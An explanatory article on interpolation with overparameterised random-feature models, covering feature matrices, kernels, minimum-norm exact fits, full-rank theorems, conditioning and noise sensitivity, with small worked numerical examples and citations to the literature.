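# Interpolating training data with overparameterised random-feature models: conditioning, uniqueness and test error

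## What is a random-feature model, and what does it mean to interpolate the data?

A random-feature model learns a function from examples using a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. The first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, so fitting the model is linear regression with one coefficient per hidden unit. Theorists use it as a test case because it is simple enough for exact calculation and, like much larger networks, can match its training data perfectly yet still predict well on new data.

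Suppose there are m training samples: inputs x_1, …, x_m, each a list of d numbers, with labels y_1, …, y_m. The model is

f(x) = Σ c_k φ(x, ω_k), summed over k = 1, …, N.

The user picks the formula φ and a probability distribution, draws the weight vectors ω_1, …, ω_N independently from that distribution, and keeps them fixed. Each function φ(·, ω_k) is a random feature. Only the coefficients c_k depend on the labels. The model is overparameterised when N is greater than m, meaning that it has more adjustable coefficients than samples.

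Most of the literature uses one of two choices of φ. A Fourier feature is exp(i⟨x, ω⟩), where ⟨x, ω⟩ is the inner product of the input x and the weight ω. It equals cos⟨x, ω⟩ + i sin⟨x, ω⟩, a wave across the input space whose direction and frequency depend on ω, and its absolute value is always 1. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) feature is max(0, ⟨x, ω⟩), which is zero on one side of a plane through the origin and rises linearly on the other. With ReLU features, the model is a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, so *To Grok Grokking* (2026) treats it as a special case of linear regression.

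Random features were introduced to reduce the computation that kernel methods need. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a similarity function k(x, z), the kernel, and training it involves an m by m table of similarities. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) replaced the table with a modest number of random features whose products approximate the kernel. On a census dataset with 18,000 training examples, Fourier features with 500 random frequencies gave a 5% error in 36 seconds, against 9% in 13 minutes for an exact support vector machine (a standard kernel method). On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, Fourier features did much worse than the exact method, with 11.6% error against 2.2%. A second kind of random feature, built from randomly shifted grids, matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes where the exact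 method took 44 hours, so the higher error came from the choice of feature rather than from randomness itself. The method was meant to work with far fewer features than training examples, and N was far below m in all these experiments, whereas an overparameterised model has N larger than m.

### The feature matrix

Evaluating all N features at all m samples gives the m by N feature matrix A, whose entry (j, k) is φ(x_j, ω_k), the value of feature k at sample j. The model's predictions on the training inputs are the vector Ac, and training means choosing c so that Ac ≈ y. The symbols m, N and A follow *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (Chen and Schaeffer, 2021).

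Most of what follows uses one small example. It has two samples in the plane, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1), and three ReLU features with weights (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −1). These weights are round numbers used in place of random draws. The third feature is zero at both samples, so A has rows (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). If both labels equal 3, the coefficients c = (1, 1, 0) fit them exactly.

**Singular values** measure how strongly A stretches coefficient vectors in different directions. In the example, A turns the vector (1, 1, 0) into (3, 3), which is three times as long. It turns (1, −1, 0) into (−1, 1), which has the same length. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1. In general, for N ≥ m, they are the square roots of the m eigenvalues of AA*, where A* is the conjugate transpose of A (for real matrices, the transpose). Here AA* has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), with eigenvalues 9 and 1.

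The **rank** of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, or equivalently the number of linearly independent rows. The example has rank 2. If the second sample is moved to (2, 0), twice the first, the rank drops to 1, because each ReLU feature in the example doubles when its input doubles and the rows become (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0). The model can then fit only labels with y_2 = 2y_1. Drawing more ReLU features of this kind would not help, because the second entry of each new column would also be twice the first.

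The **condition number** of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 3 in the original example, and its lowest possible value is 1. Moving the second sample to (1, 0.01), very close to the first, makes the rows (1, 2, 0) and (1.02, 2.01, 0). The rank is still 2, so an exact fit to any labels still exists, but the condition number is now about 336. Unlike full rank, which a matrix either has or lacks, conditioning is a matter of degree, so a matrix counts as well-conditioned when its condition number stays below some stated moderate constant.

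### From features to kernels

Dividing AA* by N gives the empirical kernel matrix K_N, an m by m matrix with one row and one column per sample. Its entry (i, j) is the average, over all N features, of the feature's value at sample i times its value at sample j (conjugated if complex). In the example, the off-diagonal entry is (1·2 + 2·1 + 0·0)/3 = 4/3 and the diagonal entries are 5/3. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1/3, so the condition number of K_N is 9, the square of the condition number of A. Some papers report the condition number of K_N and others that of A.

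K_N is random because it depends on the weights drawn. Averaging it over all possible draws, with the data held fixed, gives the limiting kernel matrix K, and K_N approaches K as N grows. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Overparameterized Random Feature Regression with Nearly Orthogonal Data*, define both matrices this way for a broad family of features that includes ReLU. For the two samples above and ReLU weights from a standard Gaussian distribution, K has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16 off it, so its condition number is about 1.9. The three hand-picked features gave a condition number of 9, so a K_N built from only a few features can be far from its limit.

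For Fourier features with Gaussian weights, K turns out to be a famous kernel, and the calculation is short. Let each coordinate of ω have mean zero and variance σ². The product of the feature at x with the conjugated feature at z is exp(i⟨x − z, ω⟩). The number ⟨x − z, ω⟩ is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance s² = σ²‖x − z‖². Write it as sg, with g a standard Gaussian variable. The average of exp(isg) has a sine part, which vanishes because g and −g are equally likely, and a cosine part, which expands as

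cos(sg) = 1 − s²g²/2 + s⁴g⁴/24 − …

The averages of g² and g⁴ are 1 and 3, so the series averages to 1 − s²/2 + s⁴/8 − …, and carrying on with the higher powers gives exp(−s²/2). Hence

K(x, z) = exp(−σ²‖x − z‖²/2),

the Gaussian kernel. With σ = 1, two inputs at distance 1 have similarity 0.61, and two at distance 3 have similarity 0.01.

Rahimi and Recht obtained this as a case of Bochner's theorem from harmonic analysis. By that theorem, every properly scaled continuous kernel that depends only on x − z, and never yields a kernel matrix with a negative eigenvalue, is an average of Fourier features under some weight distribution. For example, weights from a Cauchy distribution give the Laplacian kernel. Rahimi and Recht also showed that, for one fixed pair of inputs, the average over N frequencies differs from the kernel by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−Nε²/2). With 1,000 frequencies,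 the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is at most 1.4%. This bound applies to a single entry of K_N, but small errors across all m² entries can add up to a large error in an eigenvalue.

### Training error and risk

The training error is the average of |f(x_j) − y_j|² over the m samples. Interpolation means that this error is exactly zero, so f matches every label, including any noise in it. Suppose that each label is the value of an unknown target function plus random noise. The risk is then the mean squared difference between f and the noiseless target on new inputs, as in *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020). A natural baseline is the zero predictor, which outputs 0 everywhere, and a fit with higher risk than this is worse than not fitting the data at all.

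The small example shows that zero training error does not determine the risk. The third feature is zero at both samples, so c = (1, 1, c_3) fits the labels exactly for any c_3. At the new input (−1, −1), the first two features are zero and the third equals 2, so the prediction is 2c_3, which can be any number. The risk therefore depends on which exact fit is chosen. The usual rule chooses the one with the shortest coefficient vector, here c_3 = 0, and *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) identifies this minimum-norm interpolator as the choice that theorists study most.

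Statisticians long advised against fitting training data exactly, because a function that matches every noisy label is wrong by the full amount of the noise at every training input and may have to bend sharply between inputs. Mei and Montanari recount the traditional picture, in which test error first falls as a model gains parameters, then climbs, and is already large at the interpolation threshold. This threshold is where the model can first fit all the training data, which for a random-feature model happens at N = m.

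Classical learning theory backed the advice with theorems, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If a class of functions has limited capacity, or flexibility to fit arbitrary labels, then training error is probably close to the error on new data. The two errors are no longer close when a model interpolates noisy labels. In regression, if the noise has variance τ², no predictor can have a mean squared error below τ² on fresh noisy labels, while the interpolator's training error is zero. The gap is therefore at least τ² however much data there is. This rules out training error as a guide to the interpolator's quality, but it doesn't determine whether the risk, which compares f with the noiseless target, is large or small. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical theorems give conditions that guarantee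 good prediction, and a method without that guarantee may still predict well.

Experiments on wide neural networks made that gap in the argument hard to ignore. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels and no explicit safeguard against overfitting, it classified every training image correctly and 85.75% of the test images. With random labels, it again classified every training image correctly, but only 9.78% of the test images, about what guessing would give. Because the true labels are mostly correct, this comparison alone does not show that fitting noise is harmless. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all of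 them, and test error rose steadily with the fraction, so fitting the noise made predictions worse but did not erase what the networks had learned from the correct labels.

The puzzle also arises outside deep networks. The same authors fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with a Gaussian kernel and got 46% test error. Passing the images first through an untrained convolutional network with 32,000 random filters reduced the error to 17%, and adding a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the coefficient vector, lowered it only to 15%. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) credits Belkin and colleagues with showing, in theory and experiment, that harmless interpolation also occurs in kernel methods. Random-feature models are worth studying largely because they show the same phenomenon while being linear in all the parameters they learn. There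 is still no agreed explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the popular one, a preference for "simple" interpolators, lacks a theorem linking that kind of simplicity to good prediction.

### How far the model stands in for a neural network

In a random-feature model, only the last layer is trained. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) places random-feature models and fully trainable networks at opposite ends of a scale, according to the proportion of hidden units whose weights are trainable. At the random-feature end, training is a linear least-squares problem. Anywhere else on the scale, it is generally non-convex, so an algorithm may settle on a suboptimal solution.

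Fixing the features makes the training problem easier, but the features then cannot adapt to the target. He and colleagues cite an earlier result for standard Gaussian inputs, which shows that approximating even a single ReLU neuron can require the number of random features or the size of their coefficients to grow exponentially with the input dimension d, whereas a trainable network needs only one unit. *To Grok Grokking* relies on the fact that a wide enough random ReLU network can approximate any such neuron as closely as desired. The two results are consistent because the required width may be extremely large. In one five-dimensional case with badly scaled random weights, He and colleagues calculate that making about 4% of the hidden units trainable yields 90% of the improvement available from training them all. The calculation concerns an upper bound on approximation error, although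 their training runs show a similar pattern.

Moniri and Hassani (2026) explain in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* that when m, N and d grow in proportion, a random-feature model learns only the linear part of the target. A target such as ⟨x, β⟩² − 1 on standard Gaussian inputs, with β a fixed unit vector, has no linear part, so in that regime the model would do essentially no better than the zero predictor. They also show that two gradient steps on the first layer, with suitable step sizes and the same data in both, can pick up directions that the linear part misses. Results on random features therefore carry over to the question of how exact fitting and good prediction can coexist, but carry over poorly to anything that depends on a network finding its own features.

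### Other papers' letters

The literature has no common notation, which can cause misreadings. For example, m is the number of samples in one paper and the number of features in another. Yu and Schaeffer (2025), in *Regularized Random Fourier Features and Finite Element Reconstruction for Operator Learning*, write M for the number of training samples when they define the feature matrix, but m when they discuss its conditioning. They had already used m for the number of points at which they observe each output function.

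| Source | Training samples | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Schaeffer | m | N |
| Yu and Schaeffer | M, later m | N |
| Mei and Montanari | n | N |
| Wang and Zhu | n | N |
| Moniri and Hassani | n | N |
| He and colleagues | n | m |
| Rahimi and Recht | N | D |

Other papers often use p for the number of parameters, which is N in a random-feature model, and some papers on deeper networks use d_1 for the width of the first layer. Scaling also differs. Wang and Zhu multiply the sum by 1/√N and arrange the feature matrix with one row per feature, as the transpose of A. In a minimum-norm fit, the factor changes the coefficients but not the fitted function. It also changes the effect of a given ridge penalty λ, so λ values from two papers should be compared only after checking the scaling in each.

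## When does an exact fit exist, and in what sense is it unique?

The model can fit every label vector exactly if and only if the feature matrix A has rank m, the number of samples. The predictions Ac are combinations of the columns of A, weighted by the coefficients c. These combinations fill the whole m-dimensional space of label vectors when the rank is m, and only a lower-dimensional subspace when the rank is smaller. Having at least as many features as samples is necessary, since N columns span at most N dimensions, but it isn't sufficient. For example, suppose that each feature is ⟨x, ω⟩² and that the inputs are points (a, b) in the plane. Every feature is then a combination of a², ab and b², so the rank never exceeds 3, and even a million such features cannot fit arbitrary labels on four samples.

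If A has rank m and N exceeds m, exact fits exist but are never unique. The vectors u with Au = 0 form the null space of A, which has dimension N − m, and adding any nonzero one to an exact fit gives another exact fit. The exact fits therefore form an affine subspace of dimension N − m.

The example used throughout this section has two samples and three features. Let A have rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let the labels be y = (1, 2). The coefficients must satisfy c_1 + c_3 = 1 and c_2 + c_3 = 2. One solution is (0, 1, 1), and the null space of A consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), so the exact fits are the vectors (t, 1 + t, 1 − t) for any number t. At a new input with features (1, 0, 0), the prediction is t.

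Two different coefficient vectors can also give the same function. If the model contains the same feature twice, shifting weight from one copy to the other changes no predictions. A null-space vector has no effect at the training inputs, so it matters for prediction only if it has an effect at new ones.

### The shortest exact fit

The squared length of (t, 1 + t, 1 − t) is 2 + 3t², which is smallest only at t = 0, so (0, 1, 1) is the unique shortest exact fit in the example.

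The same holds for any A of rank m. Look for an exact fit of the form ĉ = A*z, which is a combination of the rows of A (conjugated if complex). It must satisfy AA*z = y. At rank m the eigenvalues of AA* are all positive, so AA* has an inverse and

ĉ = A*(AA*)⁻¹y.

Any other exact fit is ĉ + u, where u is a nonzero vector in the null space of A. Since ĉ = A*z, the inner product of ĉ with u equals the inner product of z with Au, which is zero, so ĉ and u are perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖ĉ + u‖² = ‖ĉ‖² + ‖u‖², so every other exact fit has a larger norm than ĉ. In the example, AA* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which gives z = (0, 1), so ĉ is the second row of A, (0, 1, 1).

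The matrix A*(AA*)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A when A has rank m. If the rank is lower, AA* has no inverse and some labels have no exact fit, but exactly one of the coefficient vectors that minimise the squared training error is shortest. For the rank-1 matrix of the previous section, with rows (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0), the closest prediction to the labels (3, 3) is (1.8, 3.6), and the shortest coefficient vector that produces it is (0.36, 0.72, 0). A minimum-norm least-squares fit therefore always exists and is unique, but it interpolates only if the labels lie in the column space of A.

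The fitted function can also be written without coefficients. Let k_N(x) be the row vector whose j-th entry is the average, over the N features, of the feature's value at x times its conjugated value at sample j. Substituting ĉ into the model gives

f(x) = k_N(x) K_N⁻¹ y,

where K_N is the empirical kernel matrix AA*/N and the factors of N have cancelled. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, uses this correspondence to treat ridgeless regression on features and ridgeless kernel regression as one method. At an input where the example's features equal (2, 1, 1), their products with the two rows of A sum to 3 and 2. Weighting these by z = (0, 1) gives the prediction 2, the same as from the coefficients (0, 1, 1). So the minimum-norm function depends on the features only through their products. Rotating the list of features, for instance,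 changes the coefficients but leaves the function alone.

### Two other routes to the same fit

Ridge regression minimises ‖Ac − y‖² + λ‖c‖² for some λ > 0. Its solution is unique whatever the rank, because the penalty makes the objective strictly convex. The singular value decomposition shows what happens as λ shrinks. It supplies perpendicular unit vectors v_i in coefficient space and u_i in label space such that A turns v_i into s_i u_i, where s_i is a singular value. Write y_i for the component of the labels along u_i, and b_i for the component of the coefficients along v_i. The ridge problem splits into a separate one for each i, which is to minimise |s_i b_i − y_i|² + λ|b_i|². The solution is

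b_i = s_i y_i / (s_i² + λ).

As λ falls to zero, s_i/(s_i² + λ) tends to 1/s_i if s_i is positive, and if s_i is zero it equals zero for every λ. Any component of c outside the span of the v_i only adds to the penalty, so it is zero. The limit is the minimum-norm least-squares fit, which is why statisticians call that fit "ridgeless". In the example, λ = 1 gives (0.125, 0.625, 0.75), λ = 0.1 gives about (0.03, 0.94, 0.97), and the limit is (0, 1, 1). The component along v_i reaches only the fraction s_i²/(s_i² + λ) of its limit, so how small λ has to be depends on the singular values.

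Gradient descent reaches the same point with no penalty at all, provided that it starts at zero. Each step replaces c by c + τA*(y − Ac), for a fixed step size τ. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a two-line proof that it works for any τ up to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A*A. Steps of that size converge to some least-squares solution. Every step adds a combination of the rows of A, so the iterates never leave the row space, and the minimum-norm fit is the only least-squares solution there. In the decomposition above, k steps from zero give

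b_i = (1 − (1 − τs_i²)^k) y_i / s_i,

which tends to y_i/s_i, slowly where s_i is small. With τ = 1/3, the example moves from zero to (1/3, 2/3, 1), then to (2/9, 7/9, 1), and the remaining distance to (0, 1, 1) shrinks by a third at each further step.

From any other starting point, gradient descent keeps the starting point's component in the null space. If it starts at (3, 0, 0), it ends at (1, 2, 0), an exact fit with squared length 5 instead of the minimum of 2. Drawing the initial output coefficients at random, as is common in neural networks, will therefore not produce the minimum-norm fit.

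Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, calculate what such a leftover costs in one idealised case. The N features are independent standard Gaussian variables, the labels are a linear function of them plus noise, and m and N grow in a fixed ratio. The authors add to the minimum-norm fit a null-space vector u whose direction is random and independent of the target. The expected squared error on a new input then rises by the average of ‖u‖². This follows from expanding a square. With uncorrelated features of unit variance, the risk is the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones. If β denotes the true coefficients, that distance is

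‖ĉ + u − β‖² = ‖ĉ − β‖² + ‖u‖² + 2⟨u, ĉ − β⟩,

and the last term averages to zero because u and −u are equally likely.

The lemma covers random moves, but some particular moves would reduce the test error. Adding exactly the part of β that lies in the null space would remove the error due to the missing directions, but the labels contain no information about that part, since A maps it to zero. The features of a real random-feature model are also correlated, so a random move increases the test error on average by the mean squared change it makes to predictions at new inputs, which may be much smaller or larger than ‖u‖².

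### The choice of norm and of scale

The data give no reason to prefer Euclidean length over other norms. If we keep the example's A but change the labels to (1, 1), the exact fits are (a, a, 1 − a).

| Quantity minimised | Exact fit | Prediction where the features equal (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 1/3 |
| Sum of absolute values | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Largest absolute value | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |

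Minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values tends to set many of them to exactly zero, and Chen and Schaeffer analyse it as an alternative for heavily overparameterised models. Unlike minimising Euclidean length, it doesn't always give a unique answer. With one sample, two features both equal to 1 and a label of 1, every coefficient pair (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1 fits the label exactly and has the minimum sum of 1.

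Even with the Euclidean norm fixed, the fit depends on the units of the features. Go back to the labels (1, 2) and double the second feature. The model can represent the same functions as before, but the second feature now needs only half the coefficient for the same effect, so using it costs less. In terms of the original features, the minimum-norm fit moves from (0, 1, 1) to (1/3, 4/3, 2/3), and the prediction at the input with features (1, 0, 0) changes from 0 to 1/3. In general, multiplying feature k by a positive number d_k turns the fit into

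c = PA*(APA*)⁻¹y,

with P the diagonal matrix of the squares d_k². Multiplying all features by the same number leaves the function unchanged, because P then cancels. In a random-feature model these scales come from the formula for φ and the weight distribution, so "the" minimum-norm fit already contains a modelling choice.

Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, ask which exact fit is best on average. They take the labels to be a linear function of the features plus noise, with the true coefficients drawn at random from a distribution of known covariance. They compare all exact fits that are linear in the labels, including the minimum-norm fit. The fits may depend on the training inputs, the features' covariance, the signal-to-noise ratio and the covariance of the true coefficients, but not on the true coefficients or the noise. The best of these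 fits has a closed form. It is the ridge estimate that would be best without the exact-fit requirement, plus the correction that fits the labels while changing predictions at new inputs as little as possible. Gradient descent can find this fit if it starts from that ridge estimate and each step is multiplied by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix.

The optimal fit can improve on the minimum-norm fit by an arbitrarily large amount. In one of their examples, with N = 2m, half the features have variance 1 and the other half have a small variance ρ. As ρ falls to zero, the risk of the minimum-norm fit grows roughly in proportion to 1/√ρ, while that of the optimal fit stays bounded. With signal strength and noise variance both 1 and ρ = 0.01, the limiting formulas give a risk of about 5 for the minimum-norm fit and at most about 1.25 for the optimal fit. The zero predictor does better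 than either, with a risk of about 0.5. No exact fit can match that here, because even one constructed with full knowledge of the true coefficients and the noise would still have to reproduce the noise, giving it a risk of about 1.

The optimal fit depends on the features' covariance, which is rarely known. Estimating it by the training features' covariance, with or without adding a multiple of the identity, does not help, because the corrected steps stay in the row space and gradient descent from zero still ends at the minimum-norm fit. In Oravkin and Rebeschini's experiments, an estimate that favours sparse inverse covariance matrices came very close to the optimum. They also derive the optimal fit for random-feature regression when the target is linear in the inputs, but their unbounded gap is for ordinary linear regression.

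### Do random features give full rank?

For Fourier features the answer is yes, with probability one, as soon as N ≥ m, the inputs are distinct and the frequencies ω have a probability density. The argument adds the columns one at a time. Suppose that the columns so far span less than the whole space. They then all satisfy some linear relation with weights a_1, …, a_m, not all zero. The next column satisfies it too only if

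a_1 exp(i⟨x_1, ω⟩) + … + a_m exp(i⟨x_m, ω⟩) = 0.

Waves with distinct x_j are linearly independent, so the left side is nonzero for some ω. It is an analytic function of ω, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function, if nonzero somewhere, is zero only on a set of volume zero. A random ω therefore falls outside that set with probability one, so each of the first m columns raises the rank by one.

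For other features, an often cited source for the probability-one claim is *Extreme learning machine* (Huang, Zhu and Siew, 2006), whose title is their term for a network with a random, untrained first layer. Their theorem covers features of the form g(⟨x, ω⟩ + b), where b is a random bias. It states that m such features on m distinct samples give an invertible matrix with probability one, for any infinitely differentiable g and any continuous distribution of weights and biases.

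As Holzmüller points out, this is false. The function g = 0 is infinitely differentiable and makes A the zero matrix. The theorem remains false if polynomials are excluded. Let g(x) be exp(−1/x) for positive x and 0 otherwise, which is also infinitely differentiable. If every ⟨x, ω⟩ + b is negative, which can happen with positive probability, A is again zero. The proof relies on the claim that a certain infinite system of equations has no solution, which nobody had shown. The proof uses only properties of g that the exponential function shares, and for the exponential function the system can be solved. *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine* (2024) also lists incorrect steps in the proof.

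Holzmüller found only one correct published predecessor, a 2017 lemma by Nguyen and Hein for certain increasing analytic functions, and extended it. With random biases, the conditions for full rank with probability one are these:

- The m inputs are distinct and N ≥ m.
- The function g is analytic, not constant, and not a polynomial of degree below m − 1.
- The weights and biases have a joint probability density.

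The sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU functions all qualify, so the 2006 conclusion was right for the sigmoid networks that people mostly had in mind. The proof uses the fact that, for N = m, the determinant of A is an analytic function of the weights and biases. It therefore needs only one choice of weights and biases that makes the determinant nonzero, and the Taylor series of g provides one.

Without biases, distinct inputs do not guarantee an exact fit, because x and −x give identical rows if g is an even function such as the cosine. Holzmüller's version for this case requires the inputs to be drawn independently from a distribution that gives no single point positive probability, so such coincidences have probability zero. It also excludes polynomials with fewer than m nonzero coefficients.

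ReLU features satisfy neither version, because the ReLU function has a kink at zero and is not analytic. With Gaussian weights and no bias, all N features are zero at a given nonzero sample with probability 2^(−N), so full rank can at best be very likely. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, prove that it is, for inputs whose directions differ enough. If the angle between any two inputs lies between θ and π − θ, then A has rank m with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

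N ≥ (8π/θ) · max(m, 4 log(1/δ)).

Their proof also adds one column at a time, but it guarantees only a probability of at least θ/(4π) that a new ReLU column lies outside the span of the earlier ones. The new column can lie outside the span because of the ReLU's kinks. Each sample's ReLU switches on at a plane in weight space, and a linear relation among the samples' feature values that involves that sample cannot hold on both sides of the plane. A small random nudge to a Gaussian weight vector crosses exactly one of the relevant planes with probability at least θ/(2π), and then at least one of the original and nudged vectors breaks the relation. Both vectors have the same distribution, so each breaks it with at least half that probability.

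For 100 inputs at least 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart and δ = 0.01, about 25,000 features are sufficient by the theorem. Far fewer may be enough, but the paper gives small examples in which the dependence on 1/θ is unavoidable.

### Full rank is not a numerical guarantee

All these theorems rule out a smallest singular value of exactly zero, but none gives a positive lower bound on it. This matters in practice because, when that value is very small, rounding can make a full-rank matrix numerically rank-deficient. Holzmüller cites one experimental study in which sigmoid feature matrices usually lacked full numerical rank and another that reached the opposite conclusion. The two results are compatible because the size of the smallest singular value depends on the distributions of the inputs and weights.

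Guaranteeing a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue takes more features than guaranteeing full rank. For ReLU features and inputs scaled to length 1, Becchetti and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of K_N is, with high probability, at least a quarter of that of the limiting kernel matrix K. The N that suffices for this bound grows like m/θ³, times logarithmic factors, compared with m/θ for full rank alone. Halving the smallest angle doubles the number of features in the rank theorem and multiplies it by about eight in the eigenvalue theorem. Unlike full rank alone, the eigenvalue bound limits the length of the coefficient vector, because ‖ĉ‖ is at most ‖y‖ divided by the smallest singular value of A.

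A random Fourier feature matrix with N = m can be invertible but poorly conditioned. With 10,000 samples, 10,000 features, and standard Gaussian inputs and weights in at least 23 dimensions, the matrix is invertible with probability one. But the expected smallest eigenvalue of K_N is at most 2/N, or 0.0002, by a bound of Chen and Schaeffer, while its eigenvalues average exactly 1.

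## What do the smallest and largest singular values control?

The singular values of A determine how long the coefficient vector has to be to fit given labels. Suppose that A has rank m, so that all labels have an exact fit, and let s_max and s_min be the largest and smallest of its m singular values. In the singular value decomposition, the minimum-norm fit ĉ has the component y_i/s_i along v_i, where y_i is the component of the labels along u_i. The squared length of ĉ is therefore

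‖ĉ‖² = |y_1|²/s_1² + … + |y_m|²/s_m² = y*(AA*)⁻¹y.

Putting s_max in place of every s_i can only lower the sum, and putting s_min there can only raise it, so

‖y‖/s_max ≤ ‖ĉ‖ ≤ ‖y‖/s_min.

The lower bound holds for every exact fit, because A stretches no vector by more than a factor of s_max. The upper bound is guaranteed only for the minimum-norm fit, since adding a null-space vector can make the norm of an exact fit arbitrarily large.

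### Two nearly identical inputs

Under the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, two inputs at distance 0.14 have similarity 0.99. Their kernel matrix has rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.99 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.01 in the direction (1, −1).

Many feature matrices A satisfy AA* = K for this K. The simplest has rows (0.9975, 0.0707) and (0.9975, −0.0707). The first feature has the same value at both inputs, so only the small second feature differs between them. Extra features that are zero at both inputs would not affect the fit. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K, about 1.41 and 0.1.

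The labels (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) have the same length, 0.141, but fitting them takes coefficients of very different sizes. Fitting the equal labels takes only the first feature, with coefficient 0.1003, so y*K⁻¹y is about 0.01. Fitting the opposite labels takes the second feature, with coefficient 0.1/0.0707 = 1.41, so y*K⁻¹y = 2. The equal labels attain the lower bound on ‖ĉ‖, and the opposite labels attain the upper bound.

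### Changes and noise in the labels

The minimum-norm fit is linear in the labels, so if the labels change by a vector δ, the coefficients change by the minimum-norm fit to δ, whose length is at most ‖δ‖/s_min. No other rule for choosing an exact fit has a smaller worst-case change, because any change w in the coefficients that keeps the fit exact must satisfy Aw = δ, and the minimum-norm fit to δ is the shortest such w. *Which constraints of a numerical problem cause ill-conditioning?* (2023) makes the same point in general terms, that requiring the shortest solution of an underdetermined linear system does not worsen its condition number. The condition number here is the worst change in the solution per unit change in the data, which is 1/s_min.

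Label noise is a random change of this kind. Suppose that the noise in each label is independent, with mean zero and variance ν². Its component along each u_i then also has variance ν², because the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors. Dividing by s_i and adding up the squares gives the expected squared length that noise adds to the coefficients:

ν²(1/s_1² + … + 1/s_m²).

For the two neighbours, the sum in brackets is 0.5 + 100 = 100.5, where the 100 comes from the weak direction. With ν = 0.1, noise adds about 1 to the squared length, which is about 100 times the squared length of the fit to the noiseless labels (0.1, 0.1).

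The sum of 1/s_i² depends on all the singular values, so a bound based on s_min alone can be far too large. Suppose there are 1,000 samples, with one singular value equal to 0.1 and the others equal to 1. The sum is 999 + 100 = 1,099, but the bound m/s_min² is 100,000. The one weak direction increases the expected squared length by only about 10%, because independent noise has just a thousandth of its expected squared length in that direction.

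For a well-conditioned matrix, the worst-case change in the coefficients from label noise is close to the average change. Chen and Schaeffer assume that no label's noise exceeds E, so the noise vector has length at most √m·E and changes the coefficients by at most √m·E/s_min. If all eigenvalues of K_N are close to 1, every singular value is close to √N, and this bound is about E√(m/N). Random noise of standard deviation ν typically changes the coefficients by about ν√(m/N).

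### Relative error

A change of 0.1 in the coefficients matters more if they have length 0.1 than if they have length 10. Dividing the upper bound on the change by the lower bound on ‖ĉ‖ gives

(relative change in ĉ) ≤ (s_max/s_min) × (relative change in y),

so the condition number limits the relative error. Changing the labels of the two neighbours from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.11, 0.09) is a relative change of 10%. The second coefficient goes from 0 to 0.141, which is a relative change of 141% in the coefficient vector. The factor is 14.1, exactly the condition number of A. *On the sensitivity of singular and ill-Conditioned linear systems* (2021) gives a bound of the same form for small errors in the matrix as well as the labels, such as those that imprecise measurements of the inputs would cause.

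The opposite labels (0.1, −0.1) are much less sensitive in relative terms. Their coefficient vector already has length 1.41, and a 10% change in the labels changes it by at most 10%. When labels lie along u_i, a relative change in them is multiplied by at most s_i/s_min in the coefficients, a factor that *A fast and accurate algorithm for solving Bernstein-Vandermonde linear sytem* calls the Chan–Foulser number. In that paper's test on a 16 by 16 matrix with a condition number of 2.3 million, the Chan–Foulser number is 1 for labels along the weakest direction, and an algorithm designed for the matrix's special structure solved that system to very high relative precision.

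This helps even when the labels lie only partly in weak directions. If a share q of their squared length lies in directions whose singular values are at most C times s_min, the coefficients have length at least √q‖y‖/(C s_min), so the factor is at most C/√q. *Optimal Solutions of Well-Posed Linear Systems via Low-Precision Right-Preconditioned GMRES* (2023) derives this for square matrices, and the same argument works for minimum-norm fits. For the neighbours with labels (0.1, 0), half of the squared length lies in the weak direction, so the factor is at most √2 instead of 14.1. However, the coefficients are large here, so their absolute error can be large even when their relative error is low.

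### Training speed

Gradient descent with step size τ multiplies the remaining error along u_i by 1 − τs_i² at every step. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) works through the case of a single coefficient with singular value s, where the error shrinks only if τ is positive and below 2/s². With many directions, τ must stay below 2/s_max², the limit for the strongest direction. Larger steps would speed up convergence along the weak directions but make the error along the strongest one diverge. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the same constraint for neural networks in the regime where a fixed kernel matrix governs training.

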